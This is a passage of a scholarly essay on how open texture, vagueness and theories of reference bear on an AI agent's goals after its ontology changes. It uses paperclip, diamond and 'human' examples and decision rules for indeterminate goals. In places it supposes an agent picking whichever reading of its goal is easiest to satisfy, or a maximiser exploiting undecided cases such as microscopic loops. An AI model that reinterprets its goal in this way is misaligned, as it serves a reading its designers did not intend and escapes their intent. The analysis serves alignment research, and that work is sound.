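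This indeterminacy differs from ordinary ignorance about what a stone is made of. In 2012, Hughes and two colleagues bought white pebbles that appeared to be Chinese nephrite at a market in Guangzhou. Laboratory tests showed that some were nephrite and others were glass. By contrast, a chemist who analysed the first piece of jadeite to reach China could have described its composition completely, but that alone would not have settled whether to call it jade.

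Damour's chemistry did not permanently settle the question. Lotus Gemology's *Broken Bangle* (2024), a history of jade's names, reports that the gem sold as jadeite is a rock made of three minerals, and recommends that the trade stop using the mineral names for it.

Shapiro agrees with LaPorte that communities make choices of this kind, but doubts that there is always an answer to whether the choice changed the word's meaning. This disagreement matters little to the reply to the critics, which needs only the claim that earlier use left the choice open. The fact that experts made a decision isn't enough to show this, because people can also decide to overrule what earlier use had settled. For example, English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex. The modern use excludes boys, whom the earlier use clearly included, so it replaced the old concept instead of sharpening it.

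### Islanders who meet an aeroplane

In 1982, the philosopher Mark Wilson described islanders who have to apply an old word to an aeroplane. Jackman (1999) adapts the example in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. The islanders, called the Druids, live where every bird flies and nothing else does. Their word "ave" applies to all these birds. They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Half of their other beliefs about aves suit "bird", and half suit "flying thing".

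One of them, Edwin, sees a plane high in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he finds that it isn't alive and concludes that not all aves are living things. If he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave. When it took off, he would have concluded that some flying things are not aves. In both versions, Edwin thinks he has corrected a false belief and that his word means what it always meant.

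Each outcome seems like a continuation because Edwin never faces a choice between two meanings. When he sees something flying, he applies a belief he has always relied on, just as he would with a distant gull. By the time the plane lands, he already counts it as an ave, so he gives up the belief that aves are alive, as anyone gives up a generalisation after finding an exception. If he first finds the plane on the ground, he starts from the other belief and keeps that one instead. Only someone who compares the two versions can see that the order of events made the difference.

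Edwin might react in neither of these ways. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* suggests that on seeing the landed aircraft up close, he would more naturally stop calling it an ave, or not know what to call it. He would then be more like Austin's speaker with the exploding goldfinch than like Jackman's Edwin. But the example doesn't depend on how he would react. If both ways of continuing are consistent with all the islanders' earlier use, that use did not determine either one.

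Jackman concludes that whichever use the islanders adopt helps determine what "ave" had meant all along. But Jackman allows that if the future is open, the meaning was not yet settled before they saw a plane. If they had died out without seeing one, the word's meaning would have stayed indeterminate between "bird" and "flying thing".

Wilson thought such cases arise almost whenever science enlarges people's view of the world. *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom, 2007) describes a real example from Wilson's later work. Engineers have several tests of hardness. Scratching works best for ceramics, striking for metals, and squeezing for rubbers and plastics. For a material with intermediate properties, more than one test may be appropriate, and the tests can disagree. Someone who starts with brittle materials and works towards softer ones may reach a different verdict from someone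 who starts at the soft end. There may be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder. Unlike Edwin, an engineer can run both tests on the same sample and see the disagreement.

### Einstein and simultaneity

None of these cases involves as large a change of ontology as the critics have in mind. Einstein's change to the concept of simultaneity comes closer. Before 1905, physicists assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever measures them. In Einstein's theory, whether distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, which is roughly the observer's state of motion. Suppose two lamps a million kilometres apart come on together in one frame. For someone travelling along the line between them at a tenth of the speed of light, they come on about a third of a second apart.

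Shapiro and Roberts find the case very close to open texture, but more complex, because it involved a new physical theory and not just an unexpected object. The lamps were no more simultaneous in every frame in 1900 than they are now. If earlier use did not single out a frame, there was already no answer to whether they came on together, although nobody could have known this. The indeterminacy looks new if one compares the old physics with the new, because the old physics gave a definite answer for every pair of events.

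A critic might insist that "simultaneous" used to mean "at the same time in every frame". The old concept would then have been determinate, but no two distant events would ever have satisfied it. The shift would have revealed that the concept was empty, like "soul" for Tegmark's AI, without creating any indeterminacy. However, physicists kept the word and made it relative to a frame. This preserved almost everything people had said with it, because the frames hardly differ at everyday speeds. If two church clocks ten kilometres apart strike at the same time for someone on the ground, the strikes are about nine trillionths of a second apart for a passenger on a fast train between them.

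### The trouble with hindsight

Like Edwin, people who grow up with a decision may not notice that anyone made it. Students today learn the pairing principle as the definition of "same size", so Cantor's answer can look like what earlier mathematicians were trying to find. Mancosu's work presents a consistent alternative, which is better evidence of an earlier choice than a feeling that things could have gone differently.

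People's expectations before the decision are also good evidence. In 1908, Henri Poincaré considered what astronomers would do if their measurements did not fit Euclidean geometry. They could give up the geometry, or keep it and say that light does not travel in straight lines. Poincaré thought everyone would prefer to keep the geometry but, as Shapiro and Roberts point out, physicists gave it up. He knew the earlier use of "straight line" as well as anyone and expected a different decision, though someone who learns modern physics first may think the term had required the physicists' decision all along.

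Sometimes the dispute continues after a definition becomes standard. Mathematicians call a function computable if some step-by-step procedure gives its value wherever it has one and gives no answer elsewhere, usually by running forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that this definition is wrong, and that the procedure should also report when there is no value. Shapiro thinks that the notion of the 1930s did not decide between the two definitions, and that the standard one has proved fruitful. Its success is a good reason to keep it, but doesn't show that it was what people meant in the 1930s.

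The opposite conclusion can also be too hasty. Kurt Gödel and George Boolos thought that mathematicians had worked with one determinate notion of a set all along, and that the axioms of set theory describe it. Shapiro suggests instead that the everyday notion of a collection could be made precise in several ways. He imagines listing his favourite things, growing fond of the collection itself and adding it to the list. Standard set theory does not allow a set to be a member of itself, but Shapiro sees no contradiction in this collection. Gödel could reply that it was never a set in the sense he had in mind. Mathematicians have since developed rival theories, but this does not show whether Gödel or Shapiro is right about the older notion.

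These examples cannot show how common latent indeterminacy is. Philosophers chose them because the decisions were difficult or surprising, so undecided cases may look more common than they are. People also apply old words to new things every day without dispute. Some of those cases were settled in advance, like the first cat to wear a collar. In others, as with Edwin's plane, an alternative may have been just as faithful but never occurred to anyone.

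## Could the answer have been fixed before anyone asked?

People may decide a hard case without realising that one answer was already correct. The mathematicians who argued about whether the picture frame was a polyhedron looked mainly at their own past use of the word, but something beyond that use might have settled the question. Several theories of meaning allow for this. If one of them is right about goal concepts, an ontological shift might neither create nor expose indeterminacy, because the goal never had any.

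### What samples of gold have in common

In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what words such as "gold" and "water" refer to depends partly on facts that competent speakers may not know, as Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*. This is a form of externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside a speaker's mind. On Kripke's account, people introduce a word like "gold" by picking out some samples and naming the kind they belong to. The word then applies to whatever has the same inner constitution as the samples, which for gold turned out to be a nucleus with 79 protons. A different metal that passed every ancient test for gold would still not have been gold.

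This would justify the commonsense response to the problem of Arbital's diamond-making agent. If the agent's carbon tokens got their meaning from real samples of carbon, they referred to atoms with six protons all along. A match for them would exist in the agent's new model, though the agent would still need a method for finding it.

One difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds, since a gold ring is also a sample of metal. *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* by Schloeder discusses two solutions. Some philosophers add a description, so that people name "that kind of soft, ductile metal". Others rely on a property that explains most of the sample's other properties, as molecular structure does for water. Schloeder argues that both solutions conflict with what happened when scientists discovered isotopes.

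In 1913, the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. No chemical test could separate the substances in any one place, but their atoms differed in weight. One of these substances was Radium G, now known as lead-206, which behaves chemically like lead. Soddy predicted that such decay products would be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought that Radium G was a different element, though inseparable from lead, and Soddy himself sometimes wrote of "distinct elements". Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade before settling on "isotopes" of one element. Schloeder found no evidence of a debate about what elements really were.

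Schloeder concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" left the choice open. If the word had already referred to everything with 82 protons, Russell's description would have been false, and scientists who cared about the facts should have tried to find that out. Yet it is hard to think of an observation that would have helped them. A defender of Kripke could answer that chemists had more pressing concerns, such as keeping the periodic table tidy. Schloeder replies that they would then have been willing to change facts for the sake of elegance, which is bad science. This reply is unconvincing, because a new definition changes only what people say with a word. Redefining "planet", for example, did not change Pluto. The lead example is still awkward for Kripke's account, because naming "that kind of thing" does not obviously settle whether chemical behaviour or atomic weight defines the kind.

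The diamond-making agent faces the same choice. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but about 1% have seven, and a diamond could consist entirely of the heavier atoms. If nothing about the original samples favoured defining carbon by its number of protons over defining it by atomic weight, the goal was already indeterminate before the agent learned about neutrons, and the change of ontology revealed this. Externalism would still settle many cases, since glass is not diamond under either definition.

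Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's claim that kinds have essences. *Externalism without Essentialism* rejects that claim as untenable given how scientists classify things. An externalist can therefore accept that the world helps to fix a word's reference without expecting it to determine whether the word applies in every case.

### Tomatoes, humans and paperclips

"Human" looks like a word for a natural kind, because the people who serve as samples share an ancestry and a genome. On this reading, a copied mind would not be human even if it talked like one, and an embryo would be human from the start. Whether the hominin ancestors were human would remain undecided, because biological kinds can have unclear beginnings. Schloeder cites LaPorte's example that if birds begin with the first feathers, it is unclear when they began, because modern feathers followed a series of more primitive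 structures.

However, someone who tells a machine to protect humans may care about thinking and feeling more than about genomes. Shapiro and Roberts ask what it takes for people to intend a term to name a natural kind, and whose intention counts. They think classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Putnam agreed that importance is relative to interests, but held that the important properties of a substance are normally those of its underlying structure. Shapiro and Roberts accept that scientific purposes matter, but see no reason why those alone should determine what a word covers.

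They add that scientists don't need concepts that cover every possible case. Biologists study creatures on this planet, or at most creatures with similar evolutionary histories, so they have had little reason to decide what to call a copied mind. The designers' purpose might settle the question if they had thought about what they wanted the machine to protect. If they hadn't, neither biology nor the instruction would settle it, and the gap would have been there before anyone built such a copy.

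Externalism helps even less with "paperclip", because steel and plastic clips have no inner constitution in common. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitive that artefact terms such as "chair" and "car" have open texture. *Inductive Kinds* offers a possible alternative. It describes a broader class that includes natural kinds and artefactual kinds that work similarly. People form these kinds when they notice that the properties of some objects cluster together. Paperclips do cluster in size, shape, springiness and use. But a cluster with clear central examples can still have an unclear boundary. For example, a perfectly shaped clip that is too small for paper resembles the central examples in everything except size and usefulness.

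We could also define paperclips by their makers' intention, which would exclude the wire that a storm bent into shape. But a machine could then make almost anything count as a paperclip just by intending it to be one, and that is surely not what the word has meant.

### Boundaries that nobody can find

The view that vagueness is only ignorance of sharp boundaries is called epistemicism, and its best-known defender is Timothy Williamson. Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Constitutive Norms, and Theories of Vagueness*, explains how an ancient paradox leads to it. Someone with no hairs is bald, and adding one hair to a bald person's head never seems to stop that person being bald. It follows, one hair at a time, that someone with 100,000 hairs is bald. Most philosophers blame the claim about adding one hair. But if B(*n*) means that someone with *n* hairs is bald, denying that claim is logically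 equivalent to

∃*n* (B(*n*) ∧ ¬B(*n* + 1)).

There is then some number of hairs at which a person is bald but would not be with one more. Most philosophers look for a way to soften this conclusion, but epistemicists accept it.

If epistemicists are right, there is an exact size below which a shrinking clip stops being a paperclip. A goal about paperclips would then be determinate before and after a shift in ontology, so the shift could neither create nor expose indeterminacy. But it could still change the goal. Williamson thinks boundaries depend on how people use words, so an agent that came to use "paperclip" differently might move the boundary and end up with a different goal.

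Whether a very intelligent agent could find the boundary depends on the version of epistemicism. According to Jackman, Williamson allows that a creature with finer powers of discrimination might see the boundaries set by current use. For such an agent, the exact size would be a difficult research problem. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, holds that nothing *makes* a borderline statement true or false, although it is one or the other. On his view, an agent with better senses and more intelligence would still have nothing to discover.

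Jackman says most philosophers find epistemicism impossible to believe. Nothing people do with the word "tall" seems to distinguish a height of 6.000056 feet from 6.000055. Epistemicists also have to explain why nobody knows where the boundaries are. Jackman adds that whether a borderline man is bald seems a different sort of question from whether the number of electrons in the universe is even, yet some epistemicists treat both as simply unknowable. Epistemicists also get less support from the paradox in the case of Waismann's cat that returns from the dead, since no series of small steps connects an ordinary cat to this one. They have to rely instead on the general principle that every statement is either true or false.

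### True however the gaps are filled

Supervaluationists think that the way we use a concept leaves some cases undecided, but they want to keep most of ordinary logic. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening of the concept, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise unsettled.

Suppose "paperclip" has only two sharpenings, one that includes clips of any size and one that requires a length of at least a centimetre. It is true that an ordinary clip is a paperclip and false that a spoonful of filings is. Whether a clip half a centimetre long is a paperclip is unsettled. But it is true that this clip either is or isn't a paperclip, because each sharpening makes one of those alternatives true. It is also true that if this clip is a paperclip, so is a slightly longer one, because no acceptable sharpening would include the shorter clip and leave out the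 longer one.

A drawback of the theory is that an "either… or" statement can be true when neither half is. Jackman compares this to saying that a card is red or blue when neither "it is red" nor "it is blue" is true. The theory also seems to draw a sharp line between definite and borderline cases, and there may be no such line.

In de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing in the third cell had two sharpenings, "third from the left" and "next to the right end". After the agent discovers the fifth cell, the first sharpening picks out cell 3 and the second picks out cell 4, so it is true that the target is one of these and not cell 5, but unsettled which one. Supervaluationism doesn't settle whether the change of ontology created or exposed this disagreement, because that depends on whether the goal already covered corridors that the agent could not represent.

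Van McGee and Brian McLaughlin, whom Jackman discusses, try to combine the two theories by separating truth from *definite* truth. Every statement is true or false, as epistemicists say, but it is definitely true only if people's use of the words and the facts together determine that it is true. This is almost the same as the D in Shapiro and Roberts's definition of open texture. One could therefore agree that "paperclip" has open texture and still insist that each tiny clip either is or isn't a paperclip. This would be little help to an agent, because a true answer cannot guide its actions if usage and the facts don't determine that answer.

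### Natural properties and natural abstractions

In the 1980s, David Lewis proposed that when several meanings fit the use of a word equally well, the right one is the most natural, meaning the one corresponding to the most genuine similarity among things. For example, every past use of "green" also fits the meaning "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards", but green is the more natural property. Schloeder mentions this idea, known as reference magnetism, as a possible answer to problems like choosing a kind from a sample, but considers it strained.

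If Lewis was right, one meaning of the goal may have been correct before the agent's ontology changed because it was more natural than the alternatives, and the change would only reveal it. This would settle the goal of standing at the right end of the corridor, but not the third-cell goal, which is indeterminate from the beginning because its two descriptions are about equally natural.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar idea in alignment research. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the work John Wentworth leads, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The hypothesis is about what minds learn, whereas Lewis's proposal is about what words mean. But if the hypothesis is true of a goal concept, an agent with a new ontology should still have something close to the old concept.

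Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when this is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that connects the observables, so that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice wants to be sure that the value of her variable follows from the value of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure of this if and only if anyone could work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call such a variable a natural latent.

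The proof has two directions. If Alice's variable Λᴬ can be read off each observable separately, then the two observables share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Λᴬ. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so if Λᴬ follows from every variable he could choose, it must follow from X₁ and from X₂ separately.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could therefore adopt a new model of physics and still find temperature in it, as long as the gas was close to equilibrium. In ordinary rooms, the change of model would leave the agent's goal as determinate as before.

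The theorem has limits that matter for other goals. Natural latents do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. The two models also have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, while an agent often replaces its ontology because the new one predicts something different. The approximate version bounds only an average over everything the agents expect to see. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, but it can differ if the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely initially, it differs only about 2% of the time. Similarly, a concept could carry over almost perfectly on average and still fail in rare cases. Waismann's cases are unforeseen, so both models may give them almost no probability, and the bound would then barely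 constrain how the concept carries over in them.

The theory is still at an early stage. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. They specify what information an abstraction has to carry, but give much less detail on how to represent it or which laws connect abstractions to each other. How a trained neural network stores such abstractions is "much more wide open". A commenter objects that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones, and "human" could have the same problem if it partly depends on whom people care about. The field is also small, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

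Experiments on neural networks offer some support for the hypothesis, though less than they first seemed to. In 2024, researchers proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

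You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they built the shortest network of links that joins all the items, then counted the links each pair of models shared. More capable vision and language models generally shared more links. But as the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely, the agreement weakened and the more capable models' advantage faded.

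This is only partly encouraging for a goal concept. Two models might both place binder clips next to paperclips without agreeing on how close they are, and neither the placement nor the distance determines what counts as a paperclip. The models also learned from human pictures and text, so their agreement may partly reflect that training data. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about an agent that abandons human science for something better.

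### Can later use settle an earlier meaning?

The example of the islanders who met an aeroplane led Jackman to temporal externalism, the view that later use can help to fix what people meant earlier. Gold is another example. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed all the usual tests for gold, and people classified their few samples of it as gold. By the time miners found large deposits in South Africa, chemists could already tell the two apart, and they treated platinum as something people had mistaken for gold. Jackman suggests that if the deposits had turned up first, chemists might have recognised two types of gold instead. Suppose John Locke had pointed to a platinum ring in 1650 and called it gold. On Jackman's view, his statement was false, but the same words would have been true if the discoveries had come in the other order.

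Jackman calls a meaning *settled* at a time if it is the same in every future still possible then. If the future was open in 1650, it was unsettled whether "gold" covered platinum, yet it is now correct to say the word never did. Jackman denies that this requires causes to work backwards in time. Someone who said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win the next election spoke truly, although the election hadn't happened yet.

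On Jackman's theory, a hard case for a goal may be unsettled before an ontological shift, but once the agent adopts a way of deciding it, the goal will have had that content all along. Later use removes the indeterminacy retrospectively, so the shift neither creates nor exposes any lasting indeterminacy. But the agent cannot choose just any content. Jackman requires the later use to preserve enough of people's firmly held beliefs and applications of the word, and no rival use may preserve significantly more.

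The theory leaves a case indeterminate if the word dies out before speakers decide it, as the islanders' word might have done, or if the community splits and its two halves decide it differently. Computer programs are easy to copy, so a single agent could become two, one of which counts tiny clips while the other doesn't. By Jackman's reasoning, the original agent's goal would then have been indeterminate about tiny clips.

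Temporal externalism relies on the truth of a common kind of attribution. In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman notes that people credit past speakers with more determinate meanings than the use of their words up to then could supply. If these attributions are true, either later use contributes to meaning or meaning depends on more than use. But they might be false and merely convenient, since they let people report old statements in modern terms. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defends the narrower claim that the theory can be true of some natural kind terms, depending on speakers' dispositions. That offers little to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, because "paperclip" is not a natural kind term.

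### What gives a machine's goal its content?

These theories mostly concern words that people use with one another. An artificial agent may have no community of speakers, and its goal may exist only as a pattern of numbers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what makes such numbers mean anything. Their example is an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but the calculations alone do not make 550 a measure of creditworthiness. Trained on different data, the same initial network could have identified people's politics or favourite films instead.

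SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and Cappelen and Dever think a system's content depends on outside facts like this. They want an externalist theory that drops the assumptions existing ones make about human speakers. If a machine's concept of a paperclip gets its content from its training in a similar way, it probably inherits gaps from the people who supplied the examples. A change in the machine's ontology would not alter that history, so it would expose these gaps rather than create them.

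In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) looks instead at how a system behaves and how it connects to its surroundings. A frog sees a small dark shape, snaps at it and swallows a metal ball. It may have been after a fly, food or just a dark moving spot, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a fact about which one it was after. But if the frog could also smell, hear, sense warmth and learn from its mistakes, fewer of these descriptions would fit its behaviour. Petersen makes the same point about a machine rewarded whenever its camera shows paperclips. Taping a picture of paperclips over the lens would earn the reward, so the machine's goal might be only to see them. If the reward also depended on the feel of the wire and the tinkle of clips landing on a pile, it would be more plausible that its goal was actual paperclips.

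On this account, a goal can become more determinate as a machine becomes more intelligent. But extra senses resolve only some of the indeterminacy. They can help the machine distinguish paperclips from pictures of paperclips. Even when it has all the information about a tiny clip, including its look, feel and weight, it may still have nothing that determines whether the clip counts as a paperclip.

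Petersen also thinks an agent could start with a vague final goal and make it more specific as it learns, much as people do with the goal of being happy. This resembles Jackman's view. The danger is that an agent that helps decide what its goal means could choose whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts its wishes to fit the facts. One safeguard is to fix the content somewhere the agent cannot change it. In an example from Bostrom, the agent must realise the values someone has described in a sealed envelope. No change in the agent's ontology would alter the text, but any gaps in the writer's words would remain.

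Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that approaches to AI safety assume different theories of vagueness. They associate epistemicism with methods that learn people's preferences from their behaviour, because such methods assume that a right answer exists and the machine is only uncertain about it. They link a second view, that no single scheme can capture all human values, with the refusal of unsuitable systems such as facial recognition. They connect a third view, that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it, with research that defines fairness and tries to correct biased outcomes. They consider each approach incomplete and want the people a system affects to help decide what it should do.

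An engineer can use probabilities without believing that "human" has a hidden boundary. But Dobbe and colleagues are right to separate uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from indeterminacy, which it cannot. A machine might give a 60% probability to the claim that copied minds are human and go on studying people to find out. If nothing people have said, done or wanted settles the question, further study of those facts cannot reveal an answer. People could still decide the question and the machine could learn their decision, but unless Jackman is right about later use, that would not tell it what "human" had meant before.

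## Can an agent pursue a goal that leaves cases undecided?

An agent may have to act on its goal even when nothing settles what the goal covers. Courts are used to this problem, because lawmakers write rules with certain situations in mind and judges then have to apply them to situations nobody expected. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a rule's wording is only part of the difficulty, because the lawmakers' aim is indeterminate too.

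### No vehicles in the park

Hart's example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. He used it in a 1958 debate with another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, counts that debate among the landmarks of modern legal theory. The rule clearly bans cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it bans a child's electric toy car.

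Hart thinks lawmakers have two handicaps. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aim is partly indeterminate. By banning cars, they decided that peace and quiet in the park mattered more than letting people drive there. They did not decide whether it also mattered more than children's enjoyment of toy cars, because they never compared the two. Someone now has to compare them and choose. For Hart, this choice settles what "vehicle" means in the rule and makes the original aim more determinate.

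If he is right, a judge who asks what the lawmakers wanted might find no answer even in a perfect record of their thoughts. If the judge asked the lawmakers themselves, they might have to decide before they could answer.

Legal scholars disagree about whether this is open texture in Waismann's sense. Thornton argues that Hart borrowed the name for something closer to ordinary vagueness. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, sees only a difference of degree between Waismann's bizarre cases and Hart's everyday ones. He adds that Waismann starts with a strange object and asks what to call it, while Hart starts with a rule and asks what it covers. An agent with a goal is in Hart's position, because it already has the words and needs to know which outcomes satisfy them.

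An aim can also be unclear when the words are clear. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, similarly imagines paperclips exactly like those on our desks that nobody could ever use, because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more clips. One could accept that these are paperclips and still doubt that making them was the goal.

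Hart's lawmakers can settle the case of the toy car because they care about both peace and children. An agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no second concern to weigh against the first, so it needs another way to settle unclear cases.

### Four plans and three sharpenings

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. An agent whose goal leaves cases undecided may not have complete preferences. But it can still rank one option above another if the first is better on every sharpening of the goal (every way of deciding those cases).

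Suppose that "paperclip" has three sharpenings. The narrow one includes only ordinary clips that can hold paper. The middle one adds binder clips, and the wide one also adds wire loops far too small to hold paper. An agent has four plans:

- Plan A makes 100 ordinary clips.
- Plan B makes 60 ordinary clips and 80 binder clips.
- Plan C makes a million microscopic loops.
- Plan D makes 50 ordinary clips.

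| Plan | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 140 | 140 | 113.3 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 333,333.3 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Plans A and B both beat plan D on all three sharpenings, so the agent has a good reason to reject D without knowing in every case what counts as a paperclip. Plans A, B and C are unranked relative to each other, because each beats the other two on at least one sharpening.

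Being unranked is different from being equally good. Plans C and D are also unranked, because D is better on the narrow and middle sharpenings and C is better on the wide one. If they were equally good, A, which is better than D, would also be better than C. But A is not better than C, because C gives far more on the wide sharpening.

The same idea extends to plans with uncertain results. Let U be a set of utility functions, one for each sharpening, and let p(x) be the probability that plan p leads to outcome x. Plan p is at least as good as plan q if and only if, for every u in U,

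Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

In other words, p must have at least as high an expected utility as q on every sharpening. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) show that, given a technical condition on the set of outcomes, any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness take this form for some set of utility functions. So an agent can leave some plans unranked and still meet every other requirement of the standard theory. The theorem does not determine which plan the agent should choose when several are unranked.

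### Choosing when no plan is best

An undecided case is hard to treat as a gamble, as an example in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) shows. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that alters people so drastically that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha invests the money for his last party. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't. Refusing is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't.

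If the machine instead had a 50% chance of ending Alpha's life, he could calculate that investing had an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. He has no such probability for the real machine. He may know exactly what it will do to every particle in his body and still not know whether Omega is Alpha.

Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. In the paperclip example, Caprice permits A, which is best on the narrow sharpening, B, which is best on the middle one, and C, which is best on the wide one. It does not permit D, which is best on none. A stricter rule, Randomize, requires the agent to choose at random, with each act's chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If the three sharpenings count equally, the agent has a one in three chance of making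 nothing but microscopic loops.

Williams wants to show how it could be rational for someone in Alpha's position to invest on one occasion and refuse on another. He does not try to prove that anyone should choose this way, and he thinks indeterminacy may call for different responses in different cases. He suggests in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016) that his theory also covers choices between conflicting values. If so, it would apply to Hart's choice between a quiet park and happy children.

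Caprice can forbid a plan that looks like a sensible compromise, which many people would find odd. Suppose a fifth plan makes 90 ordinary clips and 45 binder clips. It scores 90 on the narrow sharpening, just below A, and 135 on the middle one, just below B. It also scores 135 on the third. No other plan beats it on every sharpening, but Caprice forbids it because it isn't the best on any of them. An agent that also considered averages of the sharpenings could choose it, because it has the highest average over the narrow and middle ones. Williams rejects adding such averages as ad hoc in cases of indeterminacy, and describes his theory as opposed to compromise.

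### Keeping track of earlier choices

Caprice can also permit a series of choices that together leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent starts with plan A and someone offers to swap A for C. Caprice permits the swap because C is better on the wide sharpening. Someone then offers to swap C for D, and Caprice permits that too, because D is better on the narrow sharpening. The agent ends up with D, which is worse than A on every sharpening.

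Williams avoids this by having each act rule out the sharpenings on which it was not the best choice. When the agent swaps A for C, it rules out the narrow and middle sharpenings. Only the wide one remains, and on it C is far better than D, so the agent has to refuse the second swap. This resembles Hart's point about the toy car, since the agent's first decision makes its aim more definite for later ones. But the aim it arrives at here is terrible. The method makes the agent consistent but doesn't steer it towards the ordinary clips.

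A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga shows that even consistent choices can be hard to arrange. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to wait five minutes before deciding. Alpha knows that if he waits, he will then invest or refuse at random, with equal probability. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. If he isn't, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, less than the −90 from refusing now. Caprice therefore forbids waiting, even though the offer looks like free money, because waiting is never the best option.

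Alpha could avoid this problem by deciding now what he will do in five minutes, since waiting and then investing is worth 101 if he is Omega. Williams has some sympathy for this answer but thinks it cannot cover every case, because nobody can plan for all the strange events that might happen in the meantime. The puzzle could matter for an artificial agent whose designers want it to wait for advice, because an agent that expects to choose at random after the wait may have a reason to act at once.

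Williams offers two interpretations of what happens when such an agent acts. On the first, the agent remains undecided and merely keeps a record of its choices so that they do not clash, and the gap in its goal remains after every decision. On the second, which is closer to Hart's view, the agent makes up its mind, although arbitrarily, and its choices gradually fill the gap.

### Why a maximiser may head for undecided cases

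Engineers might prefer a rule that always produces an answer. The most obvious rule averages a plan's scores over all the sharpenings. In the four-plan example, averaging picks C, with an average of 333,333.3, although C makes no paperclips on two of the three sharpenings.

Giving the wide sharpening less weight would stop C from winning only if that weight were below about one in ten thousand, assuming the other two sharpenings share the rest equally. Even a weight that low would not be safe for long, because an agent that learned to make smaller loops could make more of them from the same metal.

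The result also depends on the questionable assumption that one clip is worth the same on every sharpening. If the agent instead rescales the scores so that the best plan on each sharpening gets 1, A has the highest average, at about 0.57, compared with 0.53 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.29 for D. The concept of a paperclip doesn't determine which scale to use, so a designer who chooses one helps decide the agent's goal.

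An agent using a worst-case rule compares the plans' lowest scores instead and picks A, which yields 100 clips on every sharpening. This caution can forgo large gains, because the agent would choose A over a plan that yielded 99 clips on the narrow sharpening and 10,000 on the other two. The rule also protects only against the sharpenings the agent has listed, and if Waismann was right about open texture, nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

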